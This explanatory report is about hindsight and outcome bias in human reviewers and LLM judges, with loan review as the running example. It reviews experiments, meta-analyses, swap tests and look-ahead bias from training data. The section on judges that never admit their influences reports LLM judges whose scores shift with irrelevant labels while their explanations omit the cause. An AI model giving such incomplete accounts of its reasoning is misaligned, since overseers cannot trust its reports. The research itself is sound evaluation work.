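Earlier research had mostly found that people blame bad results more than they credit good ones. In the online survey, good luck had a stronger effect than bad luck. In the Tilburg experiment, clients who did not know the result gave an average reward of 18.86 points. A win added 9.92 points to that average and a loss subtracted 8.32, a difference in the same direction as the survey's but not statistically significant.

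The researchers suggest that people look for whatever best justifies approval. They can excuse a bad decision because it turned out well, and partly excuse a bad result if the decision was good. This fits the Heidelberg ratings, in which raters judged agents who lost less harshly if they had obeyed, but obedience made little difference for agents who won.

The rating scale may also partly explain why failure had little effect on ratings of the risky decision. People who did not know the result rated that decision 2.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a failure could lower the rating by at most 1.39 points, while a success could raise it by up to 4.61. But failure also had little effect on ratings of the cautious decision, which started near the middle of the scale, so a lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

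The odds offer another explanation. In the Tilburg and online experiments, the risky asset succeeded only a third of the time, so a success was the bigger surprise. Suppose that a person who doesn't know the result gives the average of the ratings that he or she would give after each result, weighted by their probabilities. Then

1/3 × (rise after a success) = 2/3 × (fall after a failure)

and a success should move the rating twice as far as a failure. The actual ratio in Tilburg was about 1.2, so losses had more effect there than the odds alone would predict, which leaves some room for blame.

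Brownback and Kuhn's game provides a rough check, because an agent who bought two numbers gave the player an even chance of winning. They estimate the punishment for such an agent at about $1.00 when the roll was hidden, $1.27 after a loss and $0.60 after a win. A loss therefore raised the punishment by about $0.27, and a win lowered it by about $0.40. Given the margins of error, the two effects could be equal, as an even chance would imply.

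For a loan with a 5% risk of default, the same reasoning predicts the opposite pattern. Raters expect repayment, so it should barely raise their rating of an approval, while a default should lower the rating 19 times as much (0.95 / 0.05). None of these experiments tested that prediction. The operation in Baron and Hershey's experiment had similar odds, with an 8% risk of death, but no group rated the decision without knowing the result, so the data can't show how much a success raised ratings and how much a death lowered them.

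## Expert reviewers who must estimate the risk afterwards

The raters in Baron and Hershey's experiments read the odds in the case descriptions. A credit file usually contains no odds, or only the loan officer's estimate, which the reviewer is supposed to check. A reviewer who opens the file after a default therefore has to estimate how risky the loan was while knowing that it failed.

Suppose the reviewer of the $100,000 loan concludes that the risk must have been 20%, though the officer's 5% was a sound reading of the same papers. The expected profit is then

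0.80 × $12,000 − 0.20 × $60,000 = $9,600 − $12,000 = −$2,400

instead of $8,400, and the reviewer marks the approval as a mistake. The reviewer has judged the loan by its stakes and odds, as a fair grader should, and the arithmetic is correct. The whole error is in the 20%, so it is easy to miss.

### How far a result moves the estimate

Fischhoff measured shifts of 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points in students' estimates. For something as rare as a default, odds are a more useful measure than percentage points. A 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it (by a factor of 1.96, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5). Their estimate for the outcome they had thought least likely rose from 6.3% to 12.3%, which also about doubled its odds.

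The table applies a doubling to loans with the same stakes as the example.

| Real default risk | Real expected profit | Risk as estimated after a default | Expected profit as estimated after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8,400 | 9.5% | $5,100 |
| 10% | $4,800 | 18.2% | −$1,100 |
| 15% | $1,200 | 26.1% | −$6,800 |

A typical amount of hindsight bias would leave the 5% loan looking profitable. To estimate its risk at 20%, the reviewer would have to multiply the odds of default by 4.75, which is more than Fischhoff found for any outcome. But doubling the odds would reverse the verdict on every defaulted loan with a real risk between about 9% and 16.7%, and these close calls are where the bank has most to learn from a good review.

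Repayment can cause the opposite error. The officer who skipped the page of missed payments approved a loan with a 25% risk of default and an expected loss of $6,000. If the firm repays and the reviewer doubles the odds of repayment from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, the careless approval appears to have had a 14.3% risk and an expected profit of about $1,700. The real shift might be smaller, because Fischhoff found that expected endings moved estimates less than surprising ones, and none of the endings he studied was as likely beforehand as this repayment, which had a 75% chance.

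Believing they knew the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to readers. One sentence in the passage on the war in Nepal said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the ending rated its relevance 4.28 out of 7. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, presumably because caution now looked like the cause of victory, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. In the same way, a low cash balance could seem more important to a reviewer who knows the borrower defaulted.

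Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately fit a result into everything else they know about the case, so they don't notice that their view has changed. They may also reason backwards from the result and so overlook the other paths events could have taken, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit doesn't see the wrong turns.

The officer's memory is not a reliable substitute for the reviewer's estimate. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events on the trips. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. A written estimate solves this problem, but it shows only what the officer believed, so the reviewer must still decide whether the file supported 5%.

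Two reviews of the research agree fairly well on the average size of the bias. One of them, *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004), combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), where d is the difference between the average estimates with and without the result, divided by the standard deviation. If estimates follow a normal curve, about 65% of people who know the result give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the share was slightly over 70%.

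Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, which they called small. For groups of equal size, this correlation equals a d of about 0.35. Both reviews also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the length of a river, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. A loan file is a case history, so the overall averages may be somewhat too high for loan files. However, the successful replication that FORRT lists, with 890 participants, found a d of 0.60 when people tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

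### Investment bankers and advisers

In financial markets, hindsight bias can also make people underestimate how uncertain the future is. Biais and Weber (2009), in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, modelled investors who learn about volatility, the typical size of price movements, while misremembering their own forecasts. A simple version shows how this works. If memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the result, then

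remembered surprise = (1 − w) × actual surprise

Suppose a banker expects a share to gain 4% and it gains 24%, a surprise of 20 points. If the remembered forecast moves a quarter of the way toward the outcome (w = 0.25), the banker remembers having expected 9%, which leaves a surprise of 15 points. Over many forecasts, this makes a market with 20% volatility look like one with 15%, so the banker would take too much risk. The banker would also read too much into a colleague's loss when reviewing it, because a large loss looks less like bad luck to someone who underestimates how much prices move.

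In an experiment with 66 students at Mannheim University, Biais and Weber found that hindsight bias lowered volatility estimates, as predicted. In another experiment, with 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, the more biased bankers performed worse. This correlation held after the researchers controlled for location, information, overconfidence and experience, but some other weakness could still cause both the bias and the poor performance. The experiment is mainly useful here as evidence that working in an investment bank does not make people immune to hindsight bias.

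The best available evidence comparing professionals with other people is more modest. It comes from a master's thesis, Seppälä's *Behavioral Biases of Investment Advisors* (2009), which surveyed university students, employees of an engineering company, and Finnish investment advisers who had passed a national securities examination. Participants answered questions about financial markets in late 2008, during the financial crisis, and later tried to recall their answers. The advisers generally showed less hindsight bias than the other groups. But once they knew the actual returns, they tended to exaggerate how well they had predicted them, and more experienced advisers did so more.

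An experienced adviser might therefore recall an estimate more accurately than a student but still be too confident that a bad investment was avoidable. Neither piece of research had professionals grade someone else's decision, which is what reviewers and paid raters do.

### Judges who assess auditors and directors

Direct experiments on loan reviewers are hard to find, but judges and insolvency lawyers do similar work when a company fails. They must read about a director's decisions and say whether the failure was foreseeable. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of such judgments, with 1,729 participants in total. Legal professionals who knew that the company had gone bankrupt judged the bankruptcy more foreseeable, and the director's actions worse, than did professionals who did not know.

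Both effects were stronger among participants who believed more firmly in free will. Strohmaier and colleagues used that belief as an indirect measure of the desire to blame and punish, on the theory that people who want to hold someone responsible interpret the evidence in a way that justifies it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had instead concluded, from an asymmetry in the effects they reviewed, that the main cause was probably how people process information. Both causes could affect the same reviewer. If the desire to blame is part of the cause, a reviewer who has just watched the bank lose $60,000 could be harder to correct than a student answering questions about Nepal.

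Auditors face a similar review when a company they have checked later collapses. In one experiment, 65 federal and state judges and 58 auditors from a large accounting firm evaluated auditors' work, and knowledge of the outcome affected their ratings. The judges also gave significantly lower ratings than the auditors, but this could simply mean that judges expect more from an audit, which wouldn't explain the effect of knowing the outcome. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) found the bias again in 157 state judges. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviewed research on auditors' liability and called such effects robust.

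Experience seems to reduce the bias in this setting. In *法官對審計品質之評估* (roughly, "Judges' assessment of audit quality"), 杜 and 林 found hindsight bias among judges in Taiwan, but less among those with more work experience. Strohmaier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which judges were less affected than mock jurors, and another in which judges ignored what a police search had found when assessing whether the search was justified. But they also cite a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues as finding no difference between experts and non-experts, and they warn that research on legal professionals is scarce and usually has too few participants.

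The results may be mixed partly because the experts had different kinds of expertise. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the size of the bias depended on how familiar people were with the task, and a judge who knows the law of negligence may know little about auditing. If so, a bank would do better to choose reviewers for their experience with similar loans than for their seniority. It still shouldn't expect them to recover the original 5%, because most of these experiments found some bias even in professionals.

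Reviews of this kind can also change the decisions under review. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, show in a mathematical model that auditors who expect biased judges will probably put excessive effort into their audits. A loan officer in the same position might spend days documenting a simple loan, or refuse it. Bigus and Georgiou also conclude that neither capping the damages an auditor can owe nor holding auditors liable only for gross negligence is generally an efficient answer to hindsight bias.

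### Correcting reviewers who already know

The easiest correction is to ask reviewers to disregard the result. The 80 students who tried this in Fischhoff's follow-up still showed an average effect of 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 without the instruction. The effect was 8.7 points among another 94 students, who estimated what students unaware of the result had answered. Both reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

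Explaining the bias to people beforehand may not help much either. In a series of listening experiments, participants heard a word clearly, then heard a muffled version and estimated how many of their peers would recognise it. They overestimated the number even after being explicitly warned about the error. Recognising muffled words is very different from reviewing credit files, but the warning was easier to follow in the experiments because participants knew exactly which mistake to avoid.

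Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. That average covers many techniques, so one of them could still work. In a separate experiment on memory, people who had to answer quickly showed more bias than people who had more time, so a bank that pays reviewers by the file may be increasing their bias.

**Considering other outcomes.** If people stop noticing the other ways a case could have ended, a reviewer might estimate the risk better after explaining how the firm could have repaid. Auditing researchers have tried directing evaluators' attention to other possible outcomes or to other people with a stake in the audit. Anderson and colleagues tested two corrections on their judges. One raised ratings of the auditors significantly above those from uncorrected judges who knew about the bad outcome, to essentially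 the same level as those from judges who knew no outcome.

This is the most encouraging result for professionals, but a correction that simply made judges more lenient could produce the same average. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that corrected judges still give careless audits low ratings, and that the correction also lowers ratings that are too high after a good outcome. A bank would need the same checks before using such a method on loans, because a reviewer who excuses every default, or condemns every default, doesn't distinguish good lending decisions from bad ones.

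Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) asked people almanac-type questions about physical quantities, told them the correct answers, and later asked them to recall their own. Recollections were less biased when people had given a reason for their original answer before learning the correct one. The timing is important. If a loan officer writes "steady orders, low debt, thin cash" on the day of the loan, a later default can't alter that record.

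Writing down reasons after a default does not protect a reviewer from the influence of the outcome. In Fischhoff's research, students who knew the outcome and were guessing other people's answers gave more reasons than students who had not been told an outcome. Knowing the result may make it easier to find facts that fit it. A long, detailed criticism of a failed loan is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has estimated the risk well.

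A bank could hold reviewers accountable for their process by telling them that they will have to defend how they reached each rating, whatever happened to the loan. This should help if hindsight bias comes mainly from carelessness. Hell and colleagues varied how motivated their participants were to recall their answers correctly, and found that motivation had no consistent effect by itself and mattered only in combination with other conditions. Defending a rating is different from trying hard to remember a number, so this is only indirect evidence about accountability. But together with the failure of plain instructions, it suggests that extra effort won't reduce the bias much unless reviewers also have a better method for estimating the risk.

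The remaining option is to establish which choice was best, so that reviewers don't have to estimate the risk. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* (Bachmann, 2018), participants made investment decisions with or without advice, then were randomly assigned a gain, a loss or a neutral result. The advice removed any doubt about which choice was best, and it could eliminate outcome bias in participants' ratings of decision quality, especially after bad results.

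Bachmann could define the best investment option by a minimal requirement of rationality, shared by the standard theory of choice under risk and many of its rivals, so a sensible investor would have little ground for disputing the advice. Few loan files allow that kind of certainty. A bank could tell reviewers that an approval was correct only if it already knew this, and then it would hardly need their ratings. The method is more useful for training reviewers on constructed cases with known odds, though they may not apply the lesson to real files.

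Even when advice corrected the quality ratings, people still reacted to losses. For a given perceived quality, participants who had received advice reacted more strongly to bad results than those who had decided alone, and they were also less willing to repeat the decision after a loss. A rater could therefore score a failed loan's quality fairly and still answer "no" when asked whether the bank should make the same loan again.

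## LLM judges that are told the result

A developer who asks an LLM judge to score old loan files could easily leave the repayment record in the prompt. Showing the judge the same file twice, once ending in repayment and once in default, and comparing the scores would test directly whether this matters. Searches have found no such experiment on loans or investments, though one may exist. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) is the closest in subject. It tests LLM judges on the written reasons for investments, but those judges give their scores before the returns are known. The other evidence comes from medicine, everyday events and general tests of LLM judges, so it bears only indirectly on finance.

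In a human version of this test, reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in six written cases. The two versions of each case differed only in a final sentence about the patient's outcome. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient. Most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the trainee's process, so someone who read only the feedback could have missed the influence of the outcome.

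### Estimating the odds afterwards

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models pairs of management problems that differed only in an element chosen to provoke a bias. They tested 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each in at least some of the models.

Newer models don't simply repeat the human error. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models first estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened. In separate conversations, they learned the outcome had occurred and had to give the estimate they would have made from the situation alone. Some of these prompts also included an instruction to ignore the outcome.

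Jhang ran the main hindsight test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. When told the outcome and instructed to set it aside, all of them gave lower probabilities on average than when they didn't know it, whereas hindsight bias in people raises such estimates. Flash's estimates fell by 1.94 percentage points at low effort and 3.97 at high effort. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points but Flash's high-effort estimates by only 0.85, which left them about three points below those it gave without knowing the outcome. Jhang had planned to test for an upward shift, so the downward shift is only a descriptive finding, and its cause is unclear.

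A judge that overcorrects in this way could rate bad loans as good decisions. The $100,000 loan breaks even at a default risk of about 16.7%, so the bank should refuse it if the real risk is 18%. A judge that is told about the default and estimates the risk four points too low, at 14%, would rate the decision to lend as correct.

It is far from certain that judges would err in this direction on a credit file. Jhang also cites a 2026 test by Matsuura and colleagues on clinical timelines, in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments in a way consistent with ordinary hindsight bias. A loan file is more like a patient's timeline than a two-line description of an everyday situation.

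### Good results and faulty reasoning

A model can use noisy results well when they are relevant to the question. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate online workers from an earlier experiment, using the same noisy but objective signals that human raters had seen. The model's ratings were much more accurate than the human ones and came close to the best estimate possible under Bayes' rule. They also showed no leniency, whether or not the model was told that a worker's bonus depended on them.

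This task was to estimate performance, so the signals were legitimate evidence. A judge that can see a loan officer's file, reasons and odds has to give the result almost no weight, and Rilke and Sliwka did not test whether their model could do that. Their model also did worse without objective standards. When they asked it to rate the chief executives of large American companies and give the lowest score to the worst 20%, it gave that score to only 0.2% of the executives. Asking a judge to rate a loan approval from 1 to 10 similarly gives it no objective standard.

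An LLM judge may also grade an answer by its conclusion and ignore the reasoning. CALM, a benchmark of biases in LLM judges, calls this fallacy oversight. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, give the example of an answer that reaches the correct conclusion that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 through the invalid argument that 3.8 has fewer digits.

One test for fallacy oversight, in which a judge overlooks faulty reasoning, used 500 questions with two answers each. Both answers reached the correct result, but one explained it better. In a second version, the better answer had faulty reasoning but kept its correct result. A sound judge should switch to the other answer, so an unchanged verdict is a sign of fallacy oversight.

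This test and eleven others covered seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Every typed model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and as a group they were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges. In most tests, the irrelevant change mainly flipped verdicts the typed model was unsure about. If investment results have the same effect, they will mostly change verdicts in close cases.

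Fallacy oversight is only roughly similar to outcome bias. A correct conclusion is part of a good answer to a maths question, so a judge has some reason to reward it, whereas repayment is not part of the decision to approve a loan. A judge that ignores a flawed argument about decimals might also ignore that the approver missed a page of payment records if the loan was later repaid, but a maths test can't establish that.

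### Influences that judges don't mention

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, give grounds for doubting that a developer can spot outcome bias by reading the judge's reasons. They showed six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, with invented labels such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)". They then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

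On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", but it never mentioned the date in its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's choices of creative texts shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

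All six models are older, and some labels had much less effect. Labelling answers as human-written or machine-written shifted GPT-4o's factual choices by only 6 points. A default is also more obviously relevant to a loan than a date is to an explanation, so judges might mention the default more often.

Even a judge that can check the facts itself may defer to a claim in its prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected the same database migration in two runs and confirmed both times that all 200 rows had arrived. It gave the work 0.99 in one run, but gave it 0.70 and failed it in the other, where it had received a false warning from an "expert" pre-screening. Similarly, a judge told about a default might verify every figure in the officer's file and still mark the approval down. Its explanation might mention only the low cash balance, which was already in the file at the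 time of the approval.

### How a swap test works

Changing only the result is the reliable way to detect such an influence. In an invented example, an analyst's memo recommends buying a share with a 58% chance of gaining 20% in a year and a 42% chance of losing 15%, for an expected return of 5.3%.

The experimenter prepares four versions of the memo. The first contains no result, the second adds the sentence "A year later, the share had gained 20%", and the third says instead that it had lost 15%. The fourth adds a placebo, a later fact irrelevant to the decision, such as that the company repainted its offices. The placebo shows how much any extra sentence changes the score. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control, a note linking one of the answers to a software engineer.

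The judge scores each version in a new conversation, so that it can't see its earlier scores. Because the same prompt can produce different scores, the experimenter sends each version ten times and takes the average. Four memos might give these averages on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Memo (invented data) | No result | Placebo | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
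| B | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| D | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| Average | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

The last column is the paired difference, which compares each memo with itself, so differences in quality between memos cancel out. The placebo barely changes the scores, so the average gap of 1.1 points comes from the content of the result. Compared with the scores given without a result, a loss lowers the score by more (0.7 points) than a gain raises it (0.4).

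Four memos are too few for a firm conclusion. The paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.68, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.0 to 2.2 points. Sending each memo to the judge a hundred times instead of ten would barely narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between memos. With about 45 memos, the margin of error would shrink to 0.2 points. Some of those memos should be plainly bad, because a judge that gives everything a 7 would show little outcome bias only because it hardly varies its scores.

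In separate conversations, the experimenter asks the judge what chance of a gain the evidence in the memo supported. Suppose that for memo A the judge answers 58% without a result, 66% after the gain and 47% after the loss. If the evidence is open to interpretation, the result can justify some movement, but a careful reader who was evenly split between 50% and 66% should move only to about 59% after a gain and 56% after a loss. Most of the judge's 19-point gap is therefore hindsight bias.

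The experimenter can also estimate how much of the score gap comes from this error. Suppose that each 10 percentage points added to the odds in the no-result version raises the score by 0.3. The 19 percentage points then account for about 0.6 of memo A's 1.2-point gap, and the rest looks like a direct effect of the result on the score. This assumes that the two effects add up.

**Choices between two answers.** If the judge picks the better of two memos instead of giving scores, the experimenter can count changed verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and calculated

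excess = share of verdicts changed by the added information − share changed by simple repetition

If adding a loss changes 14% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 4%, the excess is 10 percentage points. An excess counted as a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above 5 points, so that a tiny but statistically significant effect wouldn't qualify.

Baron and Hershey's bypass case allows LLM judges to be compared with people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes the case's wording and recent ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision to operate 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In the listed wording, however, the successful operation had an 8% risk of death and the failed one had a 2% risk. The failed operation therefore had better odds, so the 0.78-point gap understates the bias. A swap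 test, which changes only the reported result, should give the same odds in both versions. It should also use invented companies, because a model may remember what happened to real ones.

### Correcting the judge through its prompt

The obvious correction is to tell the judge to ignore the result. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions to ignore race and gender. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with the ones it gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance from these blind answers in logits, the logarithm of the odds. A shift of 1.34 logits can move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

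| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, even though some reduced the average differences between groups. With the redacted copy, those differences were no longer statistically significant, but the individual answers were still far from the blind ones. The swap test can miss this kind of error. An instruction could make a judge give a memo a 5 after both a gain and a loss, which would pass the test even if the judge gives the same memo a 7 when no result is shown.

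Both models are older, and race is not an investment result. But when Jhang's newer models were told to set an outcome aside, their estimates also failed to match those they gave without seeing it. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites evidence that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore a misleading number removes its effect. The researchers therefore changed the order of steps in their system instead of the wording of its prompts.

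A developer can ask the judge for a score, then reveal the result and ask again. If only the first score becomes the label, the result can't affect it through the prompt. The second score is less trustworthy. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that an earlier score can compromise a later one if the judge can still see it. The judge may then keep the second score close to the first for consistency, so a small change would be poor evidence that the judge is not biased by the result.

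Asking a model for an early score can also change its final score. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate guilt in six criminal cases, sometimes with an extra rating after half of the evidence. GPT-4o's final ratings depended on the order of the evidence and on whether it had given the extra rating. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove these effects.

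Jhang also asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one and took the weighted average. When Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort was told to set the outcome aside, this method changed its average error from −3.99 points to +0.54. Results were mixed in another task, where models were told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates reduced Sonnet's error by 4.19 points but increased that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 10.68. The five estimates are not independent, because they come from a single answer by a model that has already been told the outcome.

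Christian and Mazor's most successful method was to send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. When they gave the original model the copy's answer, the original usually adopted it but sometimes overrode it. A bank can avoid these overrides by using the copy's score directly.

The bank should also do the redaction itself. When Christian and Mazor let the models decide whether to consult a copy of themselves, GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% to 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if it didn't know them. Its redactions sometimes left in a "he" or "she". The equivalent mistake in a loan file would be deleting the word "default" but leaving in a note from the collections department. Even a fully redacted file can't remove a result that the copy learned from its training text.

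## LLM judges that remember the result

Suppose a memo recommends selling Kodak shares on July 28, 2020, and a bank deletes everything about what happened next before giving the memo to an LLM judge. Kodak had just announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The press covered the episode for months, so the coverage is probably in the training data of large models trained since then. The judge could therefore mark the memo down for missing a gain that the prompt never mentions.

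Two things have to happen for the result to reach the score:

- company name and date → recalled price rise
- recalled price rise → lower score for the advice to sell

Recall here means only that training has made one answer more probable than the others. A model trained on many articles about Kodak's soaring share price will tend to answer "up" when asked about that day. The same association can change the score the model gives the memo, even if the model's explanation never mentions the rise. Researchers have measured recall directly, but their evidence about its effect on judgments comes from models that make forecasts rather than score memos.

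Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

### Asking for the result without the evidence

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures recall in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers gave the model a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, but no news or financial data. They asked whether the share price went up or down that day, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one, so the researchers could read the probabilities of "up", "down" and "unknown". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the probability of "up" was about 0.9999.

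They call the model's total commitment to an answer its lookahead propensity, or LAP:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If the model gives "up" 0.55, "down" 0.15 and "unknown" 0.30, LAP is 0.70.

The researchers ran this query for the companies and dates of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. LAP was at least 0.95 on about 23% of company-days, while on 42% the model put almost all the probability on "unknown". The yearly average peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. The model's training data end in December 2023, and in 7,806 queries about 2024, LAP stayed below 0.0001. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain by anything except the training text.

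But a model can give a confident answer without having memorized the result. When the gap between P(up) and P(down) rose by one standard deviation, the next day's return was only 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of the standard deviation of returns. The recalled direction therefore carried little information on average, and Kodak is an extreme case.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether memory affects forecasts. They write a contaminated forecast as

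forecast = justified forecast + γ × L × surprise

where L is how strongly the model remembers the result, γ (gamma) is how much it uses such memories, and the surprise is the part of the result that nobody could have predicted. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 2% and the share gains 12%. With L = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the model forecasts 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 6%. Its error falls from 10 points to 6, so memory looks like skill.

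If this happens, forecasts should be more accurate where recall is stronger. The model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher at a LAP of 0 and 0.30 points higher at a LAP of 1.

News coverage could also explain this difference, because heavily covered events are easier to remember and their headlines may predict returns better. In 2024, when the model could not have remembered the results, LAP had no significant extra effect, but it hardly varied that year, so the test could not have detected much. Better evidence comes from the recall query, which gave the model no headline but still predicted returns on days with above-median LAP, though not on other days. The test also can't measure γ, so it can show that memory affects forecasts but not by how much.

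Recall was much rarer for a less publicised result. LAP was below 0.2 in 96.3% of cases where the question was whether a company's capital spending had risen or fallen in a given quarter. A model's training data probably contains even less text about the default of a small private firm.

### The HindsightBench audit

Hindsight can influence a judge even if it doesn't remember a particular default. Knowing about the financial crisis could be enough to make the approval of a loan in early 2008 look reckless. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models from seven developers for this kind of knowledge.

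The models read monthly snapshots of the American economy and predicted market directions. The 258 snapshots ran from January 2005 to June 2026 and contained only figures published by the date in question. Jia prepared four versions of each:

- the original, with its date and background information
- a masked version, without the date or any background that would identify it
- the masked version with the date put back
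- the original data with a date 66 months off.

For each model, Jia calculated how much more often it made pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. The first column of results below shows how many percentage points this gap grew when Jia put the date back. The second shows how closely predictions followed the false dates, measured as the gap with months sorted by their false dates minus the gap with months sorted by their true ones. The last column shows how often the model could name the year of a masked snapshot from before 2025.

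| Model | Effect of the date | Pull of a false date | Year identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18% |

Both date effects were statistically significant in all six 2026 models and in four of the five 2025 models. Neither was significant in the 2024 models, though only three of those gave a usable result for the date itself. Jia can't say whether newer training methods or more recent training text caused the change.

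Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. Its recall of market directions ended exactly at its official training cutoff, which suggests real memory, but neither the true date nor the false one significantly changed its predictions. A high score on a recall query is therefore not enough to show that a judge's ratings are contaminated.

Some of the date's effect may also be legitimate. An analyst in late September 2008 would have read about failing banks before the monthly statistics showed any damage, and the date could give the judge the same knowledge. The audit can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of knowing what came later.

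A full audit of a mid-priced model cost $19 to $30, but its results may not apply to the same model running in another numerical format. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect of the date was 19.3 points when the model's numbers were stored in 8 bits. With 16 bits, the effect was 5.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

### Recent cases and time-limited models

The surest protection is to use cases that occurred after the judge's training data ends. Jia estimated when each model's knowledge ended by finding the last month for which it named a market direction in more than 10% of attempts. Among the seven models with both an estimate and an official cutoff, the estimated end came three to eight months before the official cutoff in five, at the cutoff in one and a month after it in one. Relying on the official cutoff is therefore usually cautious, but Kong and colleagues cite cases in which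 models gave specific information about events after their stated cutoffs, so a gap of several months after the cutoff would be safer.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic indicators before the official release. A bank could similarly have a judge score new loans immediately, but it would have to wait years to compare the scores with defaults. If the loans all came from one recent year, the years covered might also not include a recession. And if the bank later switches to a newer judge, that model's training data may include the results, so the original scores are worth keeping.

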